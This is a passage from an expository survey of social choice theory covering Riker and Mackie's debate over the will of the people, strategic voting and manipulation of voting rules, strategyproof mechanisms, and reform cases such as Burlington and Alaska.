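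Decades later, Shepsle returned to Riker's objection in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017). Muthoo and Shepsle acknowledge that people break, reinterpret and revise rules, and ask whether rules are too unstable a foundation for studying institutions. Riker was right that the stability of institutions needs its own explanation, but institutions still matter because a rule can shape policy for decades before anyone replaces it.

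### Riker's case against the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker used these results to attack *populism*, his term for the common view that elections reveal what the people want and that governments should carry it out. His argument, as Dowding reconstructs it, is roughly as follows.

1. Different reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and nothing shows that one of these rules is the correct one.
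2. When preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the procedure. Ordinary votes don't compare every pair of options, so we usually can't tell whether there was a cycle.
3. People can manipulate any reasonable rule by controlling the agenda or voting strategically. They do so everywhere, and the result alone doesn't reveal it.
4. Either there is no such thing as the will of the people, then, or we can't recognise it in the result of a vote.
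5. Elections can still do one useful thing, which is to let voters remove their rulers. The threat of removal discourages oppression and incompetence, whether or not the result represents anybody's will.

Riker called the view in the last step *liberalism*. He described election results as arbitrary, meaning that they need not reflect voters' true preferences, not that they are random.

Riker's argument applies only to votes that express preferences. Some defenders of democracy think votes are instead judgments about a question with a right answer. If three people each have a 60 percent chance of judging correctly and decide independently, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, and larger groups do better. Dowding notes that Riker mentions a view of this kind but doesn't really attack it.

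The first premise rests mainly on invented examples. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie argues that real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, so reasonable rules tend to agree. The election data largely support him, since voters' preferences rarely form cycles. In the same data, plurality often fails to elect a Condorcet winner. That is a good reason to criticise plurality, but weak evidence that no rule can represent voters.

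Mackie accuses Riker of a plain fallacy in the second and third premises. Being unable to rule out manipulation in a particular vote doesn't mean we know nothing about voters' preferences from all votes taken together. Riker's position also contains a tension, because a politician can't design a successful agenda without a good idea of what the other voters want. If politicians can find this out, researchers should often be able to as well.

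Fear of losing office can improve a politician's behaviour only if behaving badly makes losing more likely. Dowding defends Riker by arguing that a positive correlation between performance and re-election is enough, and that voters can often tell good politicians from bad ones. This is plausible, but it implies that election results carry some information about what voters think. Someone who accepts it must give up the strongest version of the claim that results are meaningless, but can still hold that they fail to identify one correct policy.

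### The election of 1860

Riker also offered historical evidence. According to Mackie (2003), in *New dimensions*, Riker first held that cycles were common but hard to detect. He later conceded that they rarely occur naturally and argued that politicians create them on major issues, an art he called *heresthetic*. A politician who is losing brings a new issue into the debate, splits the winning coalition and builds another from the resulting factions.

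In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examined more than a dozen cases that Riker and others had put forward. He argued that manipulation should worry democrats only if it is frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy, and he concluded that all of Riker's examples were mistaken.

Riker traced even the American Civil War to a cycle that politicians had created by making slavery a national issue. In 1846, President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico, and northern members of his own party proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery there. By 1860 the Democrats had split, and four candidates ran for president. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, won a clear majority in the electoral college with 39.8 percent of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat, received 29.5 percent, the southern Democrat John Breckinridge 18.1 percent,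 and John Bell of the Constitutional Union party 12.6 percent.

Voters did not rank the candidates, so any claim about a cycle depends on estimates of their second choices. To beat Lincoln head to head, Douglas needed about two-thirds of the people who voted for Breckinridge or Bell, which seems likely given how strongly most of the South opposed Lincoln. A cycle among Lincoln, Douglas and Bell would then require Bell to beat Douglas. If every Breckinridge voter preferred Bell, he would have 30.7 percent to Douglas's 29.5 percent. He would still need nearly half of Lincoln's supporters to prefer him, a slaveholder from Tennessee, to Douglas, a senator from Illinois.

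Mackie's own estimates contain no such cycle. In *Antebellum politics concluded*, he compares five methods:

- head-to-head majorities
- the Borda count
- approval voting, with two votes for each person
- negative plurality, which elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last
- a runoff between the top two

Douglas wins under all five methods, and all except negative plurality give the same full ranking, with Lincoln second and Bell third. If Mackie is right, voters had a coherent collective preference and the electoral system failed to follow it. He thinks defenders of democracy need not defend that system, whose designers meant it to restrain majorities. He also suggests that the South might have seceded even if Douglas had won.

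These estimates are guesses about voters who left no record of their full rankings, so they can't prove that there was no cycle, but they undermine Riker's use of the election as evidence of one. Riker's account of politicians' motives is also less damaging to democracy than it first appears, because voters had real opinions about slavery even though some politicians may well have raised it for their own advantage.

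### What Mackie's critics answer

In a review also titled *Democracy Defended*, Hinich (2005) calls Mackie's interpretation of social choice research excessively argumentative. Dowding is more generous about the history and considers the case studies the best part of the book. But he points out that Mackie leaves out the flying club, a clear example of successful agenda manipulation, on the grounds that it is distasteful.

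Dowding's main objection is theoretical. Mackie defends the Borda count with a story about a reception that can serve only one drink. Five people from a business school rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer beats coffee head to head by five votes to four. With six drinks on the list, coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to 25, which seems fairer to people who don't drink alcohol.

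Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians put them at the very bottom. Beer now beats coffee in the Borda count by 61 points to 56, although the theologians object to beer as much as before. An organiser who wanted alcohol could lengthen the list to get this result. The theologians could respond by falsely ranking beer below the other alcoholic drinks, and coffee would then win, by 56 points to 45.

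Dowding concludes that no rule based on rankings can reflect how much the theologians' objection matters. A liberal would protect them with a special right instead of hoping that a well-chosen voting rule will protect them. His example counts against the claim that the Borda count, or any other rule, measures the general will. It doesn't show that all rules are equally good, and he agrees with Mackie that there are reasons to prefer some to others.

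Dowding also defends a limited version of Riker's conclusion. Few voters find the person they would most like in office on the ballot, so an election can't reveal what people would choose from all the possibilities. But he rejects the claim, made by some economists and political scientists, that this makes markets superior to democracy. Purchases don't always reveal what people most want either, since someone who buys beer may prefer champagne but be unable to afford it.

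## Strategic voting in theory and in practice

Dowding's theologians could save coffee by falsely ranking beer below drinks they liked even less. They would be voting *strategically*, which means casting whichever ballot is likely to produce the best result, even if it misstates their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that ordinary rules for choosing among three or more options sometimes reward a false ballot. It does not show how often this happens, how easily voters can spot the opportunity, or how many of them take it.

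### False ballots in the 100-voter election

In the original election, 40 voters rank L, C, R, 35 rank R, C, L, and 25 rank C, R, L. Under both plurality and instant-runoff voting, some voters can get a result they prefer by putting a different candidate first.

| Rule | Honest winner | Who can gain | False first choice | How many it takes | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | L | C's 25 supporters | R | 6 | R |
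| Plurality | L | R's 35 supporters | C | 16 | C |
| Instant runoff | R | L's 40 supporters | C | 8 | C |

Under plurality, C's supporters only need to know that L is ahead and that R is the closest challenger. R's supporters need to know that enough of them will switch to C for C to beat L. But if both groups switch, their switches can partly cancel out. If 6 of C's supporters vote for R while 16 of R's supporters vote for C, then C gets 35 votes and R gets 25, and L still wins with 40.

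To vote strategically under instant-runoff voting, L's supporters need to know that L would lose the final to R and that C would beat R. If eight of them rank C first, L has 32 first places, C has 33 and R has 35. L drops out and C wins the final by 65 to 35. If only seven do so, C drops out and R wins as before, so they are no worse off for trying.

A false ballot can also backfire. The Borda count elects C, and R's supporters might try to help R by ranking C last. This takes points from C but gives them to L. R can't win however many of them do this, and if 23 do, L wins with 103 points to C's 102 and R's 95.

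### What voters need to know

Unlike real voters, the theorem's manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. But under plurality, a rough idea of how others will vote is often enough to vote strategically. Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026), in *From strategic voters to strategic options*, give the example of a British voter who likes the Greens best, then Labour, and dislikes the Conservatives. She thinks that Labour and the Conservatives are both well placed in her constituency and that the Greens have almost no chance. Those beliefs are enough for her to see that a vote for Labour is more useful than a vote for the Greens.

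Voting strategically is harder in a close three-way race, because voters have to weigh how much they care about each outcome as well as how likely it is. *Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan, 2019) discusses the Colne Valley constituency in 2010, where the Conservatives won and the Liberal Democrats finished just ahead of Labour. A Labour supporter would have done better to switch to the Liberal Democrats if they liked them almost as much as Labour, but not if they liked them little more than the Conservatives. Voters do have decent information about which parties are competitive in their constituency, because forecasts rarely got this wrong, even when they got the winner wrong.

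Voting strategically takes more foresight under instant-runoff voting, and some of its supporters argue that this complexity will lead people to give up on strategy and vote honestly. When Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this in a laboratory, complexity did make strategic voting harder, but participants tended to use a rule of thumb instead of ranking the options sincerely. A complicated voting rule may therefore lead people to cast ballots that are neither honest nor well calculated.

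### Whether computation protects a rule

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe from manipulation in practice if working out a successful false ballot took too long. They showed that under one version of Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, officials can find the winner quickly, but working out such a ballot is *NP-hard*, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that instant-runoff voting has the same property.

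Other rules lack this protection. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave a simple method for voting strategically under plurality and the Borda count. The voter puts the option they want to elect in first place, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that won't overtake the first one if ranked there. If no remaining option fits a place, no false ballot can elect the voter's chosen option.

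Even where finding a strategic vote is NP-hard, it becomes difficult only when there are many candidates. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, and a voter can try them all. With ten there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check easily.

NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and typical ones may be easy. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied three-candidate elections in which all rankings are equally likely. They showed that under any rule that treats the candidates alike and isn't close to a dictatorship, a randomly chosen false ballot helps a randomly chosen voter often enough that a computer can find opportunities to manipulate by trial and error. Toby Walsh later ran experiments on instant-runoff voting with artificial and real ballots. In almost every election, his program quickly found a way for one voter to manipulate the result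 or proved that there was none.

Campaigns have computers and polling data, even if most voters don't. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024) presents methods that shrink an election to a smaller one before searching for the best way to add or change ballots. The paper applies them to ranked polling for the 2024 Republican primary and shows that several candidates would have gained most by boosting another candidate instead of themselves. Such a plan would depend on accurate polls, but computing it would not be an obstacle.

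### One vote in a large electorate

In the 100-voter election, no single voter can change any of the results. This is normal in large electorates. The Conservatives won Oxford West and Abingdon very narrowly in 2010, yet Eggers and Vivyan estimate the chance of a tie for first place there at about 8 in 100,000. Across all their respondents, the largest expected gain from a strategic vote was about 0.0008 points on the 0–10 scale respondents used to rate the parties.

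If voters cared only about this gain, few would bother to vote, let alone work out a strategy. Once people are at the polling station, voting for a second choice takes no more effort than voting for a favourite, and many seem to choose as if their vote might decide the result.

Voters also get help with voting tactically. According to UK Election Analysis' *Tactical voting*, one campaign group published a list of 451 constituencies where voters could defeat the Conservatives in 2024. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* reports 6.15 million hits on the group's own tactical voting website. Someone who follows this kind of advice can vote strategically without knowing any of the numbers behind it. Parties plan around tactical voting too. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in February 2026?* (2026) reports that Downing Street expected fear of the right-wing party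 Reform UK to be enough to bring Green and Liberal Democrat voters over to Labour.

### How many people vote strategically

Best for Britain, which campaigned for tactical voting, says that 17 percent of voters cast a tactical vote in 2024. Academic estimates are often lower, but they depend heavily on what researchers count as tactical voting.

Eggers and Vivyan used surveys of 24,923 people from the British elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They combined each person's ratings of the parties with the chance of each possible tie in that person's constituency to work out whether voting for the favourite or for another party would give the better expected result. About a third of the respondents stood to gain from voting for another party, and 38.7 percent of these cast the vote that would help them most. Among those who had nothing to gain from switching, only 3.5 percent voted for the best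 alternative to their favourite. The gap is good evidence that people respond to the situation in their constituency. Most of those who could have gained from a strategic vote still didn't cast one, although about half did when the gain was largest.

Fieldhouse and Fisher instead relied on what voters themselves believed about each party's chances. They identified voters who could choose a party that was not their favourite but was better placed to defeat one they liked less. In the four British elections from 2015 to 2024, 28 percent of voters had such an option, and 39 percent of those took it. Strategic votes made up 10.9 percent of all votes, and their share rose from 6.5 percent in 2015 to 14.7 percent in 2024. When Fieldhouse and Fisher counted only the three leading parties in each constituency, as many earlier researchers had done, the figure fell to 5.7 percent, because many strategic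 voters prefer a small party.

The researchers inferred strategic voting from ratings, not from voters' stated motives. Only 36.4 percent of the voters they classed as strategic said that they really preferred another party with no chance of winning. Many of the others said that they had voted for the best party. Some may have meant the best party that could win, but others were probably not voting strategically.

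Voters can be strategic and still vote for their favourite candidate. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimate from Japanese election results that between 63.4 and 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of these voted for someone other than their favourite. If a voter's favourite is one of the two leading candidates, the strategic vote and the honest vote are the same. Counting dishonest votes therefore measures how often strategy changes votes, but it is a poor guide to how many people would vote strategically if their favourite were unlikely to win.

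### Plurality and instant-runoff voting compared

Supporters of instant-runoff voting often say that it lets people vote honestly, because if your favourite is hopeless, your ballot passes to your next choice. Voting dishonestly helps you mainly when your favourite could knock out a compromise candidate who would have done better in the final round, as L does to C.

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki measured how much these situations matter and summarise the results in the Journal of Politics Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* Using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents, they calculated each person's expected gain from casting the best possible ballot instead of an honest one, under both rules. They repeated this with different assumptions about how well people could predict the result and how many others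 were voting strategically.

When voters could predict the result fairly well and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under instant-runoff voting. The gap grew when predictions were worse or strategic voting was more common. But when predictions were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain under instant-runoff voting, though usually not much. Those opportunities tended to disappear when voters were less certain or others voted more strategically.

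This supports a modest version of the claim for instant-runoff voting, that voters usually lose less by voting honestly than they do under plurality. Eggers and Nowacki calculated what people could gain from a false ballot, not how many would cast one, so their work doesn't show that people vote honestly under instant-runoff voting.

### When strategic voting helps

Plurality voting elects L, whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last. If enough of those 60 vote strategically for a single challenger to defeat L, the result is better by almost any standard, so insincere voting isn't always cheating. Voters who abandon a favourite with no chance of winning are partly making up for a ballot that lets them name only one candidate.

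British voters voted strategically on a large scale in 2024. Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* describes how voters on the left backed whichever of Labour and the Liberal Democrats could beat the Conservatives locally. The Liberal Democrats went from 11 seats to 72, although their vote share rose only from 11.5 to 12.2 percent. The British Election Study's *The Liberal Democrats in 2024* reports that the party gained far fewer former Labour voters in seats where it was less likely to defeat the Conservatives.

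Such coordination is rarely complete. Myatt (2007) modelled voters who want to defeat a disliked candidate but are unsure which challenger to support, and found that each has less reason to switch if others are already switching.

Voters can also coordinate on the wrong challenger. In the 100-voter election, it takes only 6 switches to elect R and 16 to elect C, although 65 voters prefer C to R. Something similar could happen in Britain. When YouGov asked people to imagine that only two parties could win in their constituency, Labour led Reform UK by 35 percent to 31, while the Greens led it by 42 to 27. Reform UK's opponents might still gather behind Labour, simply because each expects the others to. (These are national answers to a hypothetical question, so they say little about any particular seat.)

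This coordination reduces small parties' vote totals. Nearly half of Fieldhouse and Fisher's strategic voters liked the Greens best, which implies that about 5 percent of all votes came from Green sympathisers who voted for another party. The Greens' vote share therefore understates their support. Strategic voting is also somewhat unfair between voters. Eggers and Vivyan found that older and richer people voted more strategically than younger and poorer people, who are also less likely to vote. These differences were smaller than the differences in turnout, but they add to that inequality.

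Strategic voting does the most damage when voters falsely rank a strong rival low, rather than abandon a weak favourite. When R's supporters bury C this way under the Borda count, they elect L, the candidate they like least. L would have lost if they had voted honestly.

### Restricting preferences

Since no ordinary voting rule removes the incentive for voters to misreport their preferences, theorists have tried relaxing one of the theorem's assumptions. The most useful approach applies when the options lie on a line and voters' preferences are single-peaked.

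In the earlier example, the three council members' favourite amounts for parks were 12, 14 and 18 million. If the council adopts the average of the amounts they name, Ben, who wants 18, can bring the result to exactly 18 by claiming to want 28. If it adopts the median, he gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is 14 whether he names 18 or 28.

To prove this in general, suppose an odd number of people each name an amount and the group adopts the median, $m$. Someone whose favourite is $m$ has nothing to gain. Someone whose favourite is below $m$ can't change the median by naming another amount up to $m$, and naming an amount above $m$ can only raise it. With single-peaked preferences, they like every amount above $m$ less than $m$. The same argument in reverse covers people whose favourite is above $m$, so nobody can gain by lying.

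A group can also build in a bias without losing this property. If the council adds two fixed votes for zero to its members' votes of 12, 14 and 18, the median falls from 14 to 12, and spending rises only as far as all three members want. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a course chapter on combining preferences, presents Hervé Moulin's theorem behind such *generalised median* rules and also warns that annotators in AI training may act strategically.

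The rule works only when voters have single-peaked preferences. Someone who wants a large park or none at all, but not a small one, doesn't have such preferences and may gain by lying. Deciding several issues separately can still be strategyproof if nobody's view on one depends on the others, but it can reject a set of projects that would together benefit everyone. Suppose each of three people would gain 3 from a different one of three projects and lose 1 from each of the others. Every project fails by two votes to one, although building all three would leave everyone better off by 1. Designers of school admissions restrict preferences differently, by assuming that each family cares only about its own child's place.

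### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also give people a reason to be honest. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, each person states how much money every option is worth to them. The group picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes everyone else.

Suppose three residents choose between a pool and a library:

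| Resident | Value of the pool | Value of the library | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Fay | 0 | 40 | 30 |

The library wins 70 to 60. Without Eli, the pool would have won 60 to 40, so his presence costs the other two a combined 20, which he pays. Without Fay, the pool would have won 60 to 30, so she pays 30. Dana doesn't change the result, so she pays nothing. If she exaggerated enough to get the pool, she would pay 70 for something worth 60 to her.

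In symbols, let $v_i(x)$ be the value that person $i$ states for option $x$, and let $x^*$ be the winner. Person $i$ pays

$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on what $i$ reports. So $i$ is best off, after paying, when the group picks the option with the highest total of $i$'s true value and the others' reported values. Reporting honestly ensures that the group picks that option.

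Public bodies rarely use the mechanism, for several reasons. The money (50 in this example) has to leave the group, since handing it back could give people a reason to lie again. Residents can also cheat together. If Eli and Fay each claim that the library is worth 100 to them, neither changes the result alone, so both pay nothing. And because the mechanism measures value in money, a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. Most people would object to this in a vote, though an auctioneer may accept it.

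### Leaving the choice to chance

The last way to remove the incentive to vote strategically is to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, a rule known as *random dictatorship*. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. In the 100-voter election, L has the best chance of winning, at 40 percent, even though 60 voters rank L last. R has a 35 percent chance, and C has only 25 percent despite beating both other candidates head to head.

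Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof method that never elects an option everyone ranks below another. Random dictatorship elects the first choice on a ballot drawn at random, and some people's ballots may have a higher chance of being drawn than others.

Giving up that guarantee allows other methods. For example, officials could draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is also strategyproof, and it elects C with probability two-thirds, R with probability one-third, and never L. But if the list also contained a slightly worse copy of C, officials might draw the copy and L, and the copy would win even though every voter preferred the original.

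## Choosing a voting rule and getting it adopted

Theorists have designed rules that reward honest voting and rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, but governments seldom use either. In *Voting Theory*, Nurmi (2018) concludes that the field has had only a marginal influence on political institutions. One early adopter, the French Academy, elected its officers by Borda's method but dropped it at the start of the nineteenth century.

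### Why theory has had little influence

In Nurmi's experience, politicians and officials who hear about the theorems are interested at first, then disbelieving, then amused and finally indifferent. They rarely dispute the proofs, but those who stay interested tend to doubt the assumptions.

Nurmi thinks some of these doubts are reasonable. The theorems don't show how often a rule goes wrong, and ballots that record a single name can't show it either. Some criteria also depend on hypothetical votes. To show that extra support would have made a winner lose, a researcher needs every voter's full ranking and has to recount the election with ballots that nobody cast. Legislators are hard to interest in such a result.

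Most reformers start from one complaint about the existing rule and don't compare the alternatives systematically. For example, plurality can elect a candidate whom most voters consider the worst, and a top-two runoff is an obvious remedy. Other reformers mainly want to strengthen their own side.

Amartya Sen and the economist Eric Maskin did start from theory. In 2016 they proposed that American elections should choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise hold a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places. Nurmi is glad that scholars of their standing made a clear proposal, but he isn't convinced by it. One of his examples has 14 voters:

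| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |

These preferences form a majority cycle, so the runoff decides. A and C reach it, and C wins 8 to 6. If three more people vote and rank B, C, A, there is still a cycle, but A and B reach the runoff and A wins 11 to 6. The newcomers rank A last, and if they had not voted, their second choice, C, would have won.

### Scoring the rules

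In his earlier paper, Nurmi compares twelve rules on nine criteria. The table below gives part of the comparison. Three of its rules need a short explanation:

- *Approval voting* lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
- *Kemeny's method* finds the ranking that agrees most with the voters' rankings, comparing two candidates at a time, and elects the candidate at the top.
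- *Nanson's method* repeatedly removes every candidate whose Borda score is average or lower.

A rule is *monotonic* if extra support never makes a winner lose. It is *consistent* if, whenever two groups of voters counted separately share any winners, exactly those candidates win the combined count.

| Rule | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Monotonic | Consistent | Never rewards staying home |
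|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Borda count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval voting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland's method | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny's method | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nanson's method | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

All twelve rules fail independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that criterion doesn't help anyone choose between them.

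One way to use the table is to discard any rule that another rule matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. This removes instant-runoff voting, for example, because Copeland's method does at least as well on all nine criteria. Nurmi says that only Kemeny's method, the Borda count and plurality remain, and that Kemeny's method is best if all the criteria matter equally.

His own table doesn't support this. Copeland's method has the same entries as Kemeny's, and approval voting also survives because it alone meets one of the other criteria. Counting the criteria each rule meets doesn't settle the matter either, since Kemeny's method, Copeland's method, the Borda count and plurality all meet five of the nine. (The table gives six to Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, but an example later in the paper shows that one of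 the six is a mistake.)

The count also depends on which criteria are on the list, and including near-duplicates can change which rule comes out best. One of the nine criteria requires a rule to elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. A rule that always elects Condorcet winners meets this automatically, so it gets credit twice for much the same thing. If we drop that criterion, the Borda count still meets five and no other rule meets more than four.

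### Why the criteria conflict

A better rule could not fill every cell with a yes, because some of the criteria are incompatible. The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in the 1970s that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is consistent. Two groups of voters from Nurmi's 2018 paper show why:

| Group | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | A, B, C |
| First | 3 | B, C, A |
| Second | 3 | A, C, B |
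| Second | 3 | B, A, C |
| Second | 3 | C, B, A |

In the first group, A has a majority of first places and is the Condorcet winner. In the second, the three candidates are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters and candidates alike has to declare a three-way tie. A is the only winner the groups have in common, so a consistent rule would elect A from all 17 ballots. But in the combined count, B beats A by 9 to 8 and C by 11 to 6, which makes B the Condorcet winner. No rule can therefore be consistent and also always elect the Condorcet winner.

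Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that electing Condorcet winners also conflicts with making it safe to vote. With at least four candidates and 25 voters, every rule that always elects Condorcet winners sometimes gives people a better result if they stay home. Later researchers reduced the number of voters to 12. Under a particular rule, the problem can arise with even fewer, as another of Nurmi's examples shows for Black's method:

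| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 2 | E, A, C, B, D |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B |
| 4 | D, E, B, C, A |
| 5 | E, B, A, D, C |

D beats every other candidate by three votes to two and wins. If voter 5 stays home, D only ties with C, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Borda count decides. E, voter 5's favourite, then wins with 12 points to D's 11.

This example also raises doubts about whether a Condorcet winner should always win. D, the Condorcet winner, and E have two first places each. Nobody ranks E below third, while one voter ranks D fourth and another ranks D last. A defender of Condorcet can reply that three of the five voters still prefer D to E.

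Someone choosing a rule therefore has to decide which criteria matter most, which depends on what the rule is for. Nurmi observes that consistency matters little in practice in a committee, which always counts all its ballots together. It may matter more in a country where people see regional results and expect a candidate who wins every region to win overall.

A yes-or-no table also treats a rule that fails once in a million elections the same as one that fails every year. Instant-runoff voting gets a "no" for the no-show paradox, although researchers have rarely found the paradox in real elections. Nurmi suggests comparing how often two rules fail in a plausible model of voters, or in the political culture where people will use them. These failure rates are much closer to what a designer needs to know, but estimating them takes evidence about real voters, which a list of axioms doesn't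 provide.

### Voting on the rule

A group that disagrees about the criteria could vote on which rule to use, but it would need a rule for that vote too, and the vote might settle little. In the 100-voter election, plurality elects L, instant-runoff voting elects R and the Borda count elects C. Suppose everyone knows this and ranks the rules in the same order as their winners. L's 40 supporters, for example, rank plurality first, the Borda count second and instant-runoff voting last. If the group then votes on the rules, each of the three would select itself.

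If the group chooses among these rules by plurality, plurality wins with 40 votes. If it uses instant-runoff voting, the Borda count is eliminated and instant-runoff voting beats plurality by 60 to 40. If it uses the Borda count, the Borda count wins. Each rule selects itself, so whoever chooses the rule for the first vote also determines which candidate wins.

A voting rule doesn't always select itself when a group uses it to choose among rules. If the only options are plurality and instant-runoff voting, plurality loses 60 to 40 even when the group uses plurality to decide. The economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorial ones select themselves whatever other rules are on the list.

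In practice the regress stops because some rule is already in force. A constitution or an election law sets out how people may change the voting system, usually by a yes-or-no vote on one proposal. Voters then don't have to rank several rules, but whoever writes the proposal has a good deal of power.

People may find it easier to judge rules on their merits when they don't know who would win under each. In 2010, 22 voting theorists at a workshop in Normandy considered which rule a town should use to elect its mayor. They used approval voting to choose among 18 rules, and the economist Jean-François Laslier, who was there, published the result:

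| Rule | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Instant runoff | 10 |
| Copeland's method | 9 |
| Kemeny's method | 8 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Plurality | 0 |

The theorists chose the rule they were using to count the votes. No other rule won approval from even half of them, so they agreed far more about which well-known rule was worst than about which was best. The vote included only twenty-two people at one workshop, but it suggests that a government asking experts for the correct rule would get several answers.

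### What reformers need besides a good rule

A public election has to meet requirements that don't appear in Nurmi's table. Voters have to understand the ballot, and the losers have to be able to check the count. Under plurality or approval voting, each polling station can report one total per candidate. Under a rule based on head-to-head votes, it has to report a result for every pair of candidates, or 45 results for ten candidates. Under instant-runoff voting, it has to report the full rankings.

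The 2022 Oakland school board election shows why checking the count matters. According to Todd and Volić, an error in the counting procedure made Nick Resnick the winner before officials corrected it and announced that Mike Hutchinson had won by 256 votes.

A new rule can require new software, training for officials and a campaign to explain the ballot, although a city saves money if it no longer needs a separate runoff. The law may also prevent the change. Maine's highest court advised in 2017 that instant-runoff voting in general elections for governor and the legislature would conflict with the state constitution, which gives the office to whoever has the most votes. The state therefore uses it in primaries and federal elections.

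The people with the power to change a voting rule usually owe their positions to it. In 2015, Canada's Liberal Party promised that year's election would be the last under plurality. It won a majority of seats with under 40 percent of the vote and abandoned the promise in 2017. Reformers in the United States have often avoided this obstacle by putting proposals directly to voters, though opponents can use the same method to repeal them.

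### Burlington

Burlington, Vermont, first elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting in 2006. In the next election, in 2009, the last three candidates were Bob Kiss, a Progressive and the sitting mayor, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots as they stood at that point:

| First choice | Total | Second choice | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
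| Wright | 3,297 | Montroll 1,513, Kiss 495 | 1,289 |
| Kiss | 2,982 | Montroll 2,043, Wright 371 | 568 |
| Montroll | 2,554 | Kiss 1,332, Wright 767 | 455 |

Montroll dropped out, and Kiss beat Wright by about 250 votes. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, since voters preferred him to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Kiss would also have lost if 750 of Wright's voters had moved Kiss up to first place, because Wright would then have dropped out instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

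In March 2010, Burlington voted to repeal instant-runoff voting by 52 percent to 48. Kiss had become unpopular over the finances of the city's telecommunications company, so the vote wasn't only about the failure to elect the Condorcet winner. The repeal restored an older rule under which a mayor needed 40 percent of the vote, with a runoff between the top two if nobody reached it. On the 2009 ballots, that rule would also have missed the Condorcet winner, because Wright and Kiss would have gone to the runoff and Kiss would have won again. Plurality would have been worse by Condorcet's standard, because it would have elected Wright, who loses head-to-head to both Kiss and the Condorcet winner.

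In 2021, about 64 percent of Burlington voters supported bringing instant-runoff voting back for city council elections, and in 2023 they extended it to mayoral elections. Each change also needed the state legislature's approval.

### Alaska

Alaskans adopted their voting system in 2020 with 50.6 percent of the vote. All candidates run in one open primary, and the top four go on to a general election that uses instant-runoff voting. The first test was a special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, after one of the four finalists had withdrawn. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) gives the first-choice totals as 75,799 for the Democrat Mary Peltola, 58,973 for the Republican Sarah Palin and 53,810 for the other Republican, Nick Begich. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

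Graham-Squire and McCune's table of ballots implies that Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by about 87,900 to 79,400 and Palin by about 101,200 to 63,600. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also finds from the ballot records that Begich was the Condorcet winner. If 5,400 of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won instead of Peltola.

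Republicans were angry for a different reason. Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024) quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who called the system "a scam to rig elections" because 60 percent of Alaskans had voted for a Republican and a Democrat had won. But only about half of Begich's supporters ranked Palin second, so those 60 percent were not a majority for Palin, though they did help make up a majority for Begich over Peltola. Cotton could have made a stronger case by objecting to the order of elimination.

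Plurality with the same three candidates would also have elected Peltola. Under the old party primaries, the result would have depended on which Republican won the nomination, since the ballots show Begich beating her and Palin losing to her.

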